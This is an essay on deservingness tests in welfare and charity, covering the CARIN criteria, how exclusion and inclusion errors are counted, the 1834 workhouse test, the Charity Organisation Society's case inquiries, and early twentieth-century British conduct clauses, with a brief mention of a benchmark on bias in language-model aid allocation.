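# Deservingness tests in aid allocation, from the workhouse to language models

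## What a deservingness test is and how its errors are counted

A deservingness test is a procedure that turns a judgment of deservingness into decisions about individual applicants. Writers on social policy use "judgment of deservingness" for the opinion that one applicant ought to receive help and another ought not. Charities and public agencies give a few benefits to everyone in some broad group, such as all parents of young children. Most benefits carry further conditions, and some of those conditions rest on a judgment of deservingness. Making that judgment is different from finding that someone meets a rule. A clerk can establish that a household's income falls under a limit without forming any view of the people in it, because whoever chose income as the thing to check has already formed the view.

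English law first sorted the poor into categories in 1563, according to *The Blameless and the Feckless* (Tihelková, 2025). People who wanted work but could not find it had a claim to relief, as did people too young, old or ill to work. The authorities punished a third group, people who could work but would not, with whipping, fines, the stocks and expulsion from the parish.

### Need tests and conduct tests

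A need test sets a condition on a person's resources or circumstances, such as an income below a limit. A conduct test sets a condition on a person's past or present behaviour, such as whether they drink, whom they sleep with or how hard they look for work. The Tudor categories mixed the two. A blind old man qualified because of his circumstances, while an able-bodied labourer had to show he was willing to work.

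Modern benefits also combine these tests, usually in layers. *The social legitimacy of differently targeted benefits* (van Oorschot and Roosma, 2015), a review of research on public support for welfare, distinguishes the broad group a benefit serves, such as older people or the unemployed, from the further criteria that decide who within the group gets paid. These criteria may include a means test, which is a need test based on income and savings, and a requirement to look for work, which is a conduct test.

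The two kinds of test are easy to tell apart on paper, but in practice a test of need can also become a test of conduct. Suppose an agency pays a benefit to anyone whose income is under a limit, and requires applicants to bring their payslips to an interview. One applicant misses the interview because her employer changed her shift, and the agency closes her claim without making any finding about her income. The benefit was supposed to depend only on need, yet the agency has refused her for something she did. This is a procedural denial, meaning a refusal for a missed form, interview or document, whether or not the person is entitled to the benefit. The next official to read her file may then take the missed interview as a sign that she is not really trying, even though her shift had changed.

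An agency can also mistake a need for a lack of effort. For example, it may require an unemployed man to make a set number of job applications a week. If he falls short because he is ill or has no working phone, the agency records too little effort.

### The CARIN criteria

Like lawmakers and officials, the public constantly sorts claimants, and does so in fairly regular ways. In *Who should get what, and why?*, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2000) proposed five criteria by which people judge claimants, known by their initials as CARIN. *The social legitimacy of targeted welfare* (van Oorschot, Roosma and colleagues, 2017) later collected research on such attitudes.

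Control is about blame for the need. People sympathise more with a worker whose firm closed than with one who quit. Attitude is about manner, so a claimant who seems thankful does better than one who seems demanding. Reciprocity is about what the person has given or may yet give, which favours a pensioner who has paid contributions for forty years. Identity is about closeness to "us", so a migrant may get less sympathy than a native-born neighbour in the same position. Need is the degree of hardship, so a parent with three children to feed comes ahead of a single man on the same income.

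Only the last of these corresponds to a need test. Control, attitude and reciprocity mostly concern conduct, past or present. Identity concerns neither need nor conduct, and its nearest equivalent in law is a condition of nationality or residence. Together the criteria partly explain a stable pattern in European surveys. According to van Oorschot and Roosma, people in every country surveyed rank the elderly as most deserving, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, then migrants. The elderly are not responsible for their age, they have usually paid in, and most people hope to reach old age themselves.

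Of the five, control has some of the best experimental support. In *Responsibility for impairment shapes the perceived deservingness of welfare claimants with disabilities*, Thorp and Larner (2024) tested it on disabled claimants, whom the public normally ranks among the most deserving. They showed 3,393 people in Wales and 1,707 in Scotland a short story about a man of 28 whose brain injury left him unable to work. The injury came from complications at birth, a high-speed motorcycle crash or illicit drugs, but his condition and his need for help were the same in all three versions. When the man was called David, Welsh respondents thought him least deserving of government money in the drugs version, where they rated him 4.4 points more responsible on a seven-point scale than in the birth version.

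In half the Welsh stories the man was Khalid, who had come from Yemen at the age of five. Respondents penalised Khalid in the birth version, which gave them no conduct of his own to judge, and treated him about the same as David in the other two. Thorp and Larner suggest that some respondents suspected the family of migrating for the benefits.

The criteria overlap. Looking for a job can count as a good attitude, since it seems to show gratitude, or equally as reciprocity, since it may lead to paying taxes. Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021) separated the criteria in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*. They wrote descriptions of unemployed men, all aged 35 and formerly on average pay, and varied the other details at random. Each of 360 Americans and 400 Germans read eight descriptions and set each man's benefit as a percentage of his old salary. Resigning voluntarily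 lowered the benefit by about ten percentage points compared with being laid off, and making no effort to find work lowered it by about the same amount. Eight years of contributions raised the benefit in both countries, but dependants clearly raised it only when the man had a partner and three children.

Gratitude hardly mattered. A man who called the benefit generous aid did no better in Germany than one who called it something he had earned, and only marginally better in the United States. Knotz and colleagues therefore drop attitude and add current effort as a separate criterion. Meuleman, Roosma and Abts (2020), in *Welfare deservingness opinions from heuristic to measurable concept*, had found the five original principles to be distinct dimensions in survey answers. Both results can hold, because people may endorse gratitude as a separate principle and still pay it little attention when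 they see a particular claimant's work record.

People probably act on these judgments as well as report them to pollsters. In the experiment behind *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give away money they had earned, and most gave according to the recipient's need and effort. But they differed a good deal in how much effort counted, and a minority looked after themselves. The surveys are also limited because, as *Mapping the meanings of welfare deservingness* points out, two people can give the same answer and mean different things by it, one thinking of economic redistribution and the other of cultural values.

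CARIN describes how people judge who deserves help but does not recommend that agencies judge the same way, a distinction that *Settlement deservingness perceptions of climate change, economic, and political migrant groups* makes explicit. Penalising self-inflicted need is popular, but its popularity does not settle whether an agency should do it.

### Where the judgment sits

One such judgment is that a person who resigned should get less help than a person who lost a job involuntarily. An agency can build this judgment into a decision in at least six ways, which differ in who makes the value choice and how easily others can find it.

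The plainest deservingness test is a written rule. Legislators decide, for example, that anyone who resigns without good cause must wait some number of weeks for benefits. Anybody can read the rule in the statute, argue about it and vote against the legislators responsible.

The law often leaves the decision to a caseworker. The Elizabethan Poor Law let parish officials decide who was eligible, and many modern rules contain a phrase like "good cause" that somebody has to interpret. The official then makes the value choice case by case. An outsider can see that choice in the reasons on file, if the official wrote any, or in the pattern across many files. Van Oorschot and Roosma cite American research in which black and Latina women ran a higher risk of welfare sanctions than other recipients. Thorp and Larner also worry that officials assessing individual disability claims may react to a drug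 user much as the survey respondents did, though their experiments did not test officials.

A points system moves the choice from the caseworker to whoever sets the weights. A committee might award ten points for each dependent child and deduct fifteen for quitting a job. Two children then outweigh one resignation, a trade-off few committee members would want to defend openly. If the agency publishes the table, people can at least see that trade-off.

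A proxy is something easy to observe that an agency checks in place of the thing it cares about. An agency might use roof material as a proxy for poverty, or the reason for leaving that an employer ticks on a form as a proxy for whether a worker is to blame for losing a job. The test's designers choose what to look for and what to accept as a sign of it. An outsider can read the list of proxies, but has to check them against real cases to learn how often they mislead. For example, some employers will tick "resigned" for a worker they pushed out.

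A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a case is to involve an error, fraud or future harm, and agencies use it to rank cases. If investigators in the past looked harder at people who had resigned from a job, they will have found more irregularities among them, and a model fitted to those records may rank the next person who resigned as risky, even if it has no explicit rule about resignation. Analysts make a value choice when they decide what the model should predict, and managers make another when they decide what happens to people above a cut-off. Few claimants or elected members think to look for these judgments in the training records, the definition of the outcome or the cut-off.

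The newest form of deservingness test is a prompt, the written instructions that an agency gives to a language model. The official who writes the prompt makes some of the value choices, and anyone with access to the prompt can read them. The rest come from the model's training and can be found only by testing the model on matched cases. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk 2026) found that 14 models gave less money to people who had caused their own need, even though the instructions contained no rule about blame.

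### Counting the errors

Whatever its form, a test can go wrong in two directions. Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive help and do not. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not be receiving help. As fractions:

Exclusion error = qualifying people who get nothing ÷ all qualifying people

Inclusion error = recipients who do not qualify ÷ all recipients

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a grant and 300 of them qualify. The test approves 250 applicants, of whom 200 qualify.

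| | Qualify | Do not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Refused | 100 | 650 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error is 100/300, or 33%. The inclusion error is 50/250, or 20%. The two rates have different denominators, so they cannot be added or compared directly. An agency could also truthfully report that it decided 850 of 1,000 cases (85%) correctly, even though its test turned away a third of the people it was meant for. Most of those correct decisions were the 650 easy refusals.

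Suppose another 200 people qualify but never applied. Some had not heard of the grant, some gave up on the form, and some stayed away out of shame. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of shame since the 1980s. The qualifying population is now 500, of whom 300 get nothing, so the exclusion error is 300/500, or 60%. Take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, is 40%. The inclusion error is still 20%, because the list of recipients has not changed.

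An agency can find the 50 wrong payments by auditing its own recipients. It must reopen closed files to find the 100 wrong refusals, and survey people it has no record of to find the 200 who never applied. Agencies therefore probably know much more about inclusion error than about exclusion error, even where they care equally about both.

Making the same test stricter usually lowers the inclusion error and raises the exclusion error. If the agency raises the bar and approves only 150 people, of whom 140 qualify, the inclusion error falls from 20% to about 7%. Among the original applicants, the exclusion error rises from 33% to 53%. Better information can reduce both errors, but without it, someone has to decide how many eligible people to turn away to stop one wrong payment. That is also a value choice, and it often goes unrecorded.

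Both fractions also depend on what "qualify" means. Suppose 40 of the 100 people wrongly refused had missed an interview. If the agency makes attendance a condition of the grant, those 40 no longer count as qualifying. The exclusion error among applicants drops from 100/300, or 33%, to 60/260, or 23%, even though the agency has paid no additional people. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is measured against the agency's own rule or against the need that the rule was supposed to identify.

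### The case for testing and the case against

The simplest argument for testing is that it leaves more money for each person in need. A fund of £300,000 can give £1,000 each to 300 people in need, or £300 each to 1,000 applicants, most of whom are not in need. The second argument is that testing helps secure the consent of the people who pay. Tihelková links the harshness of the early Poor Law partly to its funding from local taxes, which gave ratepayers a reason to care who got the money. In Dutch surveys that van Oorschot and Roosma cite, only 20% to 30% of people favoured an unconditional basic income and about half opposed it. Opponents objected that many recipients would not need it and that people unwilling to work would get it anyway. *Something for Nothing*, published by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argued that lax conditions are unfair to low-income working families,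 who pay for them, and to claimants who look for work but share the bad reputation of those who do not. Third, supporters of conduct tests hold that unconditional help encourages idleness and that conditions can change behaviour, though Power to Persuade's *Carrots, sticks, and individual support in the welfare system* describes many of these assumptions as contentious. Because these are claims about cause and effect, this third argument does not support a conduct test that fails to move people into work, though the other two still can.

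But testing costs money that could have gone on grants. It also burdens the people it is meant to serve, who must fill in forms, disclose their affairs and accept the label, and some of them give up. Public consent is also a weaker argument for testing than it looks. Means-tested benefits tend to be the least popular kind, even though people may well like means tests as such, and a majority in one Finnish study wanted tougher ones. Van Oorschot and Roosma explain how this can happen through a cycle they call a paradox of means-tested benefits. More conditions mean more rules to break and more suspicion of cheating, which lowers the public's opinion of the recipients, and politicians respond with stricter conditions. A related claim is that welfare systems built around the poor relieve less poverty than broader ones, because the middle class has no stake in them. Studies have sometimes contradicted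 one another on this, though van Oorschot and Roosma give most weight to a 2015 analysis, with better data over time, that supported the claim.

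## Workhouse tests and charity investigation, 1834 to 1914

### The workhouse test

In 1834 a royal commission on the English Poor Law recommended a test that would need hardly any investigators, because it worked by deterring people from seeking relief.

At that time, parishes supported the poor with a local tax. Most recipients got outdoor relief, which meant money or bread to live on at home, and in many southern parishes labourers drew it on top of low wages. The commissioners believed this had ruined the labourers' habits. They condemned every penny that made a pauper (a person on relief) better off than an independent labourer as "a bounty on indolence and vice", in a passage reprinted on the Peel Web, a history website.

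The Poor Law Commissioners wanted Parliament to abolish outdoor relief for able-bodied people and their families, apart from medical care, and offer them a place in a workhouse instead, a residential institution with plain food, compulsory work and strict rules. Life inside had to be "less eligible", meaning less attractive, than the life of the poorest independent labourer. Officials could then admit every applicant without asking any questions. The Commissioners called the offer "a self-acting test of the claim of the applicant". A claimant who turned it down got nothing, and if he accepted, "the compliance proves the truth of the claim". Economists have since studied the test as a way to work around officials' ignorance of who was in need, for example in *Incentives, information, and welfare* (Besley, Coate and Guinnane, 2004).

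The commissioners also wrote that "destitution, not merit, is the only safe ground of relief". They blamed most able-bodied pauperism on indolence, improvidence or vice, but their objection to judging merit was practical. They thought officials could never learn enough about applicants, some of whom hid their savings even from relatives under the same roof or staged scenes of misery for the inspector. Friendly societies, the workers' own insurance clubs, sent someone to check on sick members almost every day, yet fraud still ruined some of them. One club expelled a man for stirring his fire, on the ground that he must be fit for work. Parish officials were also open to pressure, since a shopkeeper who gave out relief might be refusing his own customers. The public would not trust officials to reject people, because any one of the rejected might have been honest, and officials who feared making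 that mistake gave relief to everybody.

Under the workhouse test, officials inferred need from whether a person would give up home and liberty for food, instead of measuring it. The commissioners had avoided judging individuals by judging the able-bodied poor as a class beforehand and setting the conditions of the workhouse to match.

The commissioners' evidence that the test worked came largely from parishes that had tried something similar. Officials in Marylebone, London, offered 900 able-bodied paupers work in a stone-yard at rates that could earn them 10 to 18 shillings a week, and 85 stayed. The parish inspector doubted that ten of those 85 would have stayed for a shilling a day paid mostly in bread. In St Giles, a shoe merchant offered work to all the journeymen shoemakers on relief. He prepared for more than a hundred, but fewer than twenty came and only one stayed. The commissioners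 counted those who refused or left as people who could have supported themselves all along.

A person who enters a harsh workhouse is very probably destitute, but a person who stays out may have a job, a brother with a spare bed, or nothing. An official in Lambeth said that many of the men who left his stone-breaking had found other jobs. The commissioners' own witnesses also described people who were harder to classify. A woman in Uley was in distress and believed that her family would eat better in the workhouse, but she would not take them to live among its inmates. At Cookham, the widow of a hanged horse thief asked for money to support herself and several small children. The vestry, the parish's governing committee, suspected that she had other means and told her to come to the workhouse three times a week for relief in kind. She asked for a smaller sum in cash, the vestry refused, and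 she received nothing. The Cookham report cited this as a good effect of the new system, although it conceded that the parish could not have found out whether she had other means.

The commissioners accepted that their rule might sometimes be hard on people. They believed that every exception made for a real hardship let in a whole class of fraudulent claims, so the law should make no exceptions and leave hard cases to private charity.

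Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act in 1834 and left the regulation of outdoor relief to a new central board. Real spending on relief per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, according to the economic historian George Boyer. It is less clear how widely officials applied the workhouse test. The central authorities issued orders in the 1840s restricting outdoor relief for the able-bodied, but historians disagree about how many local officials obeyed. Between 1841 and 1871, only 12% to 15% of paupers were in workhouses. A study of nine towns and London parishes around 1850, which Boyer cites, found that most prime-age men who received relief still received it at home.

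Later research has also weakened the case for having the test. *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019) used the wide variation in local rules before the reform to estimate the effects of generous relief on society, and found no evidence of the harms that the commissioners alleged. Boyer adds that employers caused some of the pauperism. Large farmers, who dominated many vestries, laid men off in slack seasons and left other taxpayers to support them until harvest. A workhouse test treats these men as if they needed a stronger reason to look for work.

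The workhouse remained unpopular. Crowds gathered outside in hard times to demand outdoor relief. According to *The Workhouse* (1992), many upper- and middle-class people accepted the new law but disliked much of what the test involved.

### The campaign against outdoor relief

Until about 1870 the principle of 1834 applied mainly to the able-bodied. Over the next decade local boards of guardians, which ran relief for groups of parishes called unions, cut outdoor relief for everyone else too, including widows, the sick and the old. Historians call this the Crusade Against Outrelief.

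In November 1869 George Goschen, the minister responsible for the Poor Law, sent a minute to London's guardians. He thought guardians and charities were undermining each other. The guardians gave too little because they expected charity to make up the difference, and charities gave because the guardians gave too little. He wanted each to know what the other was doing. Guardians could conclude that they might refuse people with an easy conscience, because organised charity would look after the deserving.

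The central board and a new charity, the Charity Organisation Society, urged local guardians to cut outdoor relief, though no new law required it. The number of people on outdoor relief fell by 33% between 1871 and 1876. The share of paupers in workhouses rose to 22% by 1880 and 35% by 1911. Ratepayers benefited. MacKinnon (1987), in *English Poor Law Policy and the Crusade Against Outrelief*, explained that the policy could save money because very few of the people who lost their outdoor relief would enter the workhouse.

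Whether a poor person could get relief at home came to depend heavily on the town. In 1893 more than 70% of paupers in Liverpool, Manchester and Birmingham were in workhouses, while most in Leeds, Bradford and Newcastle still got relief at home. A union's official position could also be misleading. Pratt concludes in a thesis that Wigan's guardians only appeared to support the campaign against home relief.

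Supporters of the campaign argued that the people who dropped off the lists had relatives who could provide for them. Neither the central board nor the Society seriously investigated this. Evidence came only with the Royal Commission on the Poor Laws of 1905 to 1909, which heard that in practically every case the relatives were too poor to give regular help, and that when they did give it, the health of the younger generation suffered. This is the best evidence available against the reasoning of 1834, because it concerns people who had refused the workhouse but were still in need.

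Boyer also writes that many working people before 1870 felt entitled to poor relief, though they hated the workhouse, and that by 1900 most found relief shameful. In York, 3,451 people received poor relief over the course of 1900, while the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree estimated that 7,230 were living in primary poverty, on incomes too low for bare physical needs. Even if every recipient was among Rowntree's poor, more than half of those poor received no relief. The comparison does not exactly measure take-up, because the law required people to be destitute to get relief, whereas Rowntree measured income.

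### How the Charity Organisation Society decided cases

The Society for Organising Charitable Relief and Repressing Mendicity, soon known as the Charity Organisation Society, opened in London in 1869. Its founders hoped to bring the city's charities together, keep a register of applicants and stop people from collecting from several places at once. They did not intend to give out much money. Most charities and guardians ignored the Society's invitation to cooperate, and it became one more charity, though it investigated applicants more closely than most.

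The 1834 commissioners had said that no officials could judge merit reliably. The Society tried to do so by collecting much more information about each person.

A case began when someone applied at a district office, or when a clergyman or a relieving officer, the guardians' own investigator, sent them there. The next step was a home inquiry, for which the founders had wanted trained volunteers, but few came forward. Octavia Hill, the housing reformer and a leading member, reported in 1874 that hardly any of her fellow workers understood that they must press an old woman to get all she could from her family before the Society considered helping. District committees therefore hired paid agents, who visited the home and then checked the applicant's account with relatives, neighbours, employers, and landlords past and present. In the reports that Skinner and Thomas (2017) studied in *'A pest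 to society'*, investigators gave opinions on housework, possessions, intelligence and the applicant's way of life, along with the household's finances.

The agent put all this into a file, which the committee's honorary secretary often read before the committee decided the case. The committee's members were volunteers, and in the East End, where supporters were scarce, gentlemen came from the West End to judge local cases. The committee could dismiss the applicant, refer the case to another body, or help with a grant, a loan or, later, a pension. If it made a grant, the agent had to make sure the applicant spent it on the stated purpose.

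*Scientific Charity in Victorian London* (Humphreys, 1993) reprints a number of the decisions that the Society published as examples. One committee refused a woman whose husband was in prison for assault, after learning that he had earned good wages and spent them on drink. Another refused a man of 22 with epilepsy, who could not find work and wanted to emigrate to Canada with his wife and child, because it saw no reason for "saddling the colony with so helpless a family". A widow asked for a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, so that she could earn a living, but the committee refused because the neighbourhood already had too many. Another widow, who had four children, asked for a mangle and received one.

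The committees applied different tests under one heading. They judged the prisoner's wife by somebody else's conduct. They held both the young man's illness and his supposed lack of thrift against him. They seem to have thought well enough of the first widow but doubted her business plan. Their doubts were reasonable, because she got a mangle from another source and had to sell it at a loss within two months.

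Skinner and Thomas read 270 Charity Organisation Society assessments, made between 1882 and 1899, for children whose families had asked the Waifs and Strays Society, a Church of England charity, to take them into care. The verdicts were inconsistent. Charles Loch, who ran the Charity Organisation Society, advised against helping William, aged seven, because his mother had had an illegitimate child after being widowed. But he advised that illegitimacy should not count against Richard, aged eight, whose file is unusual only in describing his mother as a "superior woman".

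The assessments also include an early case of an organisation treating need as bad conduct. A father with dwarfism, whose wife was in an asylum, rolled cigars too slowly to support his two sons. The Society called his character excellent and backed a place in care for one of the boys. It later withdrew its help because he was "not cooperating" and had not become self-supporting, although its earlier report had explained why he could not earn more.

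Skinner and Thomas looked only at applications that the Waifs and Strays accepted, so their sample leaves out the families it turned away. It does include cases in which the Charity Organisation Society advised against help and Edward Rudolf, the charity's founder, took the child anyway. Rudolf used the case file to judge whether the child was in hardship, while the Society mostly used it to predict how the parent would behave.

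### The figures

Humphreys took the following totals from the Society's annual reports.

| Year | Applicants | Dismissed | Referred elsewhere | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 12,506 | 4,237 (34%) | 3,909 (31%) | 4,360 (35%) |
| 1880 | 20,770 | 9,369 (45%) | 4,673 (23%) | 6,728 (32%) |
| 1890 | 21,402 | 11,579 (54%) | no clear figure | no clear figure |

Referral did not necessarily lead to help. When a member of the Society's council asked what help referred applicants had received, he learned that nobody had that information.

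The inquiries were expensive. In the mid-1880s the Society's overheads came to about seven shillings per case, while its average grant was 13 shillings and 10 pence and a typical adult on outdoor relief got about three shillings a week. In the financial year 1883–84 it spent £13,540 on running costs and £16,676 on grants, loans and pensions. Some of the running costs went on other work, such as publishing, but the proportion was still high for a body that accused other charities of waste. Lord Lichfield, one of its early backers, had said in 1872 that he would gladly spend £5 of every £20 to make sure that the rest did good.

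Outdoor relief fell sharply in the East End, where the Society worked with guardians who followed Goschen's advice closely. In April 1868 the Stepney union had 4,347 people on outdoor relief. Eight years later it had 224, and the Society's journal reported that only one case had been "considered deserving" of its help. In Whitechapel the number fell from 3,000 to 150, and three or four old people were found to merit charity. In St George-in-the-East it fell from 4,272 to 197, with at most six suitable cases. The Society took such reductions as proof of how well paupers could manage without relief. Humphreys concludes that the promised charity never reached the people the guardians had dropped.

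The Society counted refusals, whether or not the person refused should have had help, so its figures do not measure exclusion errors. The 11,579 people dismissed in 1890 probably included some who gave false addresses and some who did not need relief, since the Society had counted both groups as dismissed in earlier years. Nobody went back to the others to find out how many should have been helped, and the exclusion error depends almost entirely on that number. The following estimates assume, in the Society's favour, that everyone the committees did not dismiss both qualified and got help. The exclusion error among applicants was then about 11% if one in ten of the dismissed also qualified, and 37% if half of them did.

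Applicants were also a small and unrepresentative part of the poor. Humphreys points out that after twenty years of the Society's propaganda, most people who expected to fail its inquiry did not apply, so the figures leave them out. The rise in the dismissal rate from 34% to 54% is therefore hard to interpret. It might reflect stricter committees or a different mix of applicants, though one would expect the rate to have fallen if people likely to be dismissed were staying away.

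The Stepney figures are even less like an error rate, because a fall in the number of people on relief does not distinguish those who found work from those who moved, died, entered the workhouse or went hungry.

Loan repayments provided one rough check on the committees' judgment. In its early years the Society preferred loans to gifts because repayment was supposed to teach self-reliance. It lent only after investigating the borrower, and it expected defaults of less than 1%. In the 1880s the St Olave's committee reported that it had lent £64 and got back a little over £24. The Society's total lending fell from £1,929 in 1876 to £560 in 1890. Humphreys considers whether the inquiries failed to identify reliable people, or whether reliable people could not find steady enough work to repay. In either case, a good report told the committee little about whether the borrower would repay.

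### From "undeserving" to "not assisted"

In 1886 the Charity Organisation Society replaced the heading "undeserving" in its table of cases with "not likely to benefit", and in 1888 it changed the heading to "not assisted". The dates are from a chronology that Ritsumeikan University in Japan compiled from histories of the Society.

"Undeserving" is a judgment about a person's past, while "not likely to benefit" is a prediction about the effect of help. "Not assisted" records only that the committee refused help, without the reason.

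There is little sign that committees became more lenient as their wording softened. They dismissed 45% of applicants in 1880 and 54% in 1890. The first change in wording may have described their practice more accurately, since some refusals had never rested on bad character. The widow with too many competitors and the young man with epilepsy both appear in a report from 1884, two years before that change. The second change made the figures less useful, because readers could no longer tell a refused drunkard from a refused invalid. The Society also rearranged its other categories during the 1880s, which is why Humphreys could not separate referrals from assistance for 1890.

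Deservingness meanwhile became more important in the Society's pension work. In 1870 its council had ruled out continuous help for the permanently dependent, saying it would use up the committees' funds. By 1889–90 pensions for "special cases" were the Society's largest form of relief by far, at £17,693 out of £21,276. Pensioners were not going to become self-supporting, so committees could hardly choose them by asking whether help would restore their independence. They chose people who had led sober, hard-working and thrifty lives, or who had come down in the world. Pensioners had to be deferential and could not treat the money as a right. The CARIN criteria of control, attitude and identity are easy to recognise here. The Mile End committee wanted two shillings a week for a woman of 74, while another appeal was for ten shillings for a woman of 78 who "belongs to a better class".

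Many of the pensions were worth no more than the outdoor relief that the Society had spent twenty years calling inadequate.

The social reformer Beatrice Webb knew the Society well in the 1880s and became one of its sharpest critics. In memoir extracts reproduced in Ritsumeikan University's *COS and Beatrice Webb*, she recalled that the Society had meant to help the deserving and leave everyone else to the Poor Law, but could judge a family's past with confidence only in a few extreme cases. Merit also turned out to be unrelated to need, because the most deserving people, such as the chronically sick, were often the hardest to help. The Society then began testing whether applicants were "helpable", as one of its own papers put it. Webb complained that this test sent blameless people to the workhouse because their troubles were too large. In *The Prevention of Destitution*, she and her husband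 Sidney treated the changing labels as evidence that the scheme contradicted itself.

The Society defended its refusals in its annual report for 1891–92, writing that "we never refuse where help would be of real benefit". It said that bad character was not in itself a reason for refusal, and that help was wrong only if it would be useless to the recipient and a bad example to others. A charity with limited funds does have to consider what its money will achieve, and a single grant will not cure a chronic illness. But the Society usually counted a benefit as real only if it made the person independent, so three shillings a week that kept a sick man fed did not qualify. Under this definition, the Society could truthfully say that it never refused anyone who would benefit, because most refusals that might have been exclusion errors did not count as errors.

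In 1879 the Reverend H. R. Haweis wrote to *The Times* that the Charity Organisation Society "occasionally examines without relieving" and should never dismiss a case without sending it to the right place. According to Ritsumeikan University's *Criticism against COS*, Sir Charles Trevelyan, a leading member, replied that Haweis was right in theory, but that the Society could not find a reliable place to send everyone.

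Members of the Society believed that the findings of close inquiry justified it. In 1889 one of their committees studied 101 families, chosen for exceptional poverty, to see whether free school meals would help. It concluded that 49 families needed no material help, and that meals would be adequate for only five or six of those in real distress. Because members both set and applied the standard, a sceptic had little reason to accept these figures.

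Opinion was moving away from them. In Ritsumeikan University's *Annual Report for 1893-94*, the Society complains of demands for tea and tobacco for old people in workhouses and for outdoor relief to the aged as "a kind of right". Parliament introduced old-age pensions in 1908, though it attached its own conduct clause.

### American societies and Warner's tables

Reformers in American cities took up the London method during the 1870s and 1880s. S. H. Gurteen, an English-born clergyman in Buffalo, published a handbook in 1882 that credited the London Society with winning over the clergy, the Poor Law officials and the press. Humphreys disputes all three claims. The Americans also combined investigation with an older kind of test. Josephine Shaw Lowell, who founded the New York society, wanted applicants to do basic work such as cutting wood before they received anything, much as Marylebone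 had used its stone-yard.

The American societies accumulated thousands of case files, and Amos Warner, an economist who had worked for the Baltimore society, tried to learn from them. In *American Charities* (1894) he divided the causes of poverty into misconduct and misfortune. The Scientific American Reference Book's *Causes Of Poverty* reproduces part of the scheme. Misconduct included drink, immorality, laziness, "shiftlessness and inefficiency", crime and dishonesty, and a roving disposition, while misfortune included the lack of normal support. Warner also devised a weighted score for deciding which of a family's problems to deal with first.

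According to VCU Libraries' *Amos Griswold Warner*, Warner argued that poverty had many causes, a good number of them beyond the individual's control, while most of his contemporaries attributed personal failure to heredity. He was not trying to prove that the poor were to blame, and a table of causes could in principle support his argument if misfortune accounted for most cases.

But the figures were only as reliable as the verdicts behind them. Suppose a man loses his job, starts drinking and is evicted. An agent who meets him in the first month may record loss of work as the cause, while one who meets him in the sixth may record drink. Once a clerk has counted the cases, the recorded cause looks as factual as the man's age. The *Scientific American Reference Book* called it "a very inadequate method" to classify cases from records alone and then count them. It recommended personal knowledge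 of each family, which the London committees had paid seven shillings a case to obtain.

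## Conduct tests in state benefits, 1908 to 1970

### The pension clause of 1908

The Charity Organisation Society could refuse anyone, because nobody had a right to its money. Once governments began to pay benefits by law, legislators who still wanted to exclude people of bad character had to define bad character in writing. Officials then had to apply the definition to claimants who could complain to a member of parliament or, in the United States, go to court.

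The *Old Age Pensions Act 1908* gave British subjects aged 70 or over a right to a pension if they had lived in the United Kingdom for at least twenty years and had means of no more than £31 10s a year. They could not lose the vote by drawing it, as they could by taking poor relief. But Parliament excluded anyone who "has habitually failed to work according to his ability, opportunity, and need" to support himself and his dependants. It also excluded people who had recently taken poor relief, and anyone who had been imprisoned without the option of a fine, until ten years after release.

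To apply the work clause, an official had to judge the whole working life of a 70-year-old whose first employers were probably dead. Parliament exempted claimants who had paid into a friendly society, trade union or similar fund for ten years without a break up to the age of 60, and a husband's payments covered his wife. Ten years of subscriptions thus became a proxy for a lifetime of effort, though keeping them up also depended on wages. Thane (2008), in *The Old Age Pensions Act, 1908*, writes that friendly societies supported most skilled urban workers, while low-paid rural workers and their wives had difficulty affording the regular contributions. A farm labourer who had never turned down a day's work might therefore still have to argue his case because he could not afford the subscriptions.

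Pension officers and local pension committees applied the clause, and the Local Government Board, the ministry in charge of the Poor Law, handled appeals. In December 1908 the Labour member J. R. Clynes complained that officials were disqualifying people whom the government had said it would not exclude. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of Parliament, the minister, John Burns, replied that such people were in the same position as if the Act had never passed. In April 1910 another member told Burns that the phrase about failing to work caused constant difficulty for everyone who had to interpret it, and asked for a clearer definition. Burns agreed that individual cases were often hard to decide, but he called the difficulty "almost inherent to any such disqualification" and proposed no new wording (Hansard, 1910).

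Parliament removed the clause in 1919, most likely because officials could not apply it with any confidence, as Burns had conceded nine years earlier. Neither of Burns's answers included a count of refusals, so members could not have learned from them how often officials made mistakes.

### "Genuinely seeking work"

Britain introduced compulsory unemployment insurance in 1911. *Who Were the Unemployed*, a study of how the law sorted claimants, finds that the old division between deserving and undeserving returned as governments kept changing the rules, even though workers paid contributions. After the First World War governments also paid "uncovenanted" and later "extended" benefit to people whose contributions had run out, and who therefore had a weaker claim to have earned the money.

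Suspicion of unemployed claimants was common. In March 1921, Church Times complained, in a piece reprinted in its *100 years ago* (2021), that more than 13,000 unemployed domestic servants were drawing benefit while households searched for servants. It explained that the scheme relied on keeping benefit low enough that people would prefer work, the same reasoning as the 1834 Poor Law but without the workhouse. Clynes, by then chairman of the Labour Party, favoured withholding benefit from people who refused suitable work.

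During the 1920s, officials required claimants to be "genuinely seeking work". This was much harder to check than whether someone had refused a job offered by a labour exchange, since the exchange had made the offer itself. A claimant could fail the test without ever having turned a job down. A member of Parliament asked the Minister of Labour, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland, whether a claimant had to make a minimum number of applications a week, and whether confidential reports counted. According to Hansard, Steel-Maitland answered that it was not his place to define the phrase, and left that to the authorities who decided claims.

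According to the Social Security Administration's account of the British system for American readers, insurance officers appointed by the minister decided benefit claims. Appeals went to local tribunals called courts of referees, and further appeals went to the Umpire. Local employment committees dealt with extended benefit.

The claimant bore the burden of proof and so lost if the evidence was inconclusive. Mrs G. L. May of Southwark had paid contributions since 1920 and made her first claim in 1926. At the court of referees, she listed the places where she had looked for work. The court rejected her claim, and an MP asked what evidence it had used. In reply, the minister mentioned only her own statement, which had "failed to satisfy the Court" (Hansard, 1926). The court refused her leave to appeal to the Umpire, and the minister said he could not intervene. It is hard to see what else she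 could have brought, since employers do not usually give written proof to people they turn away.

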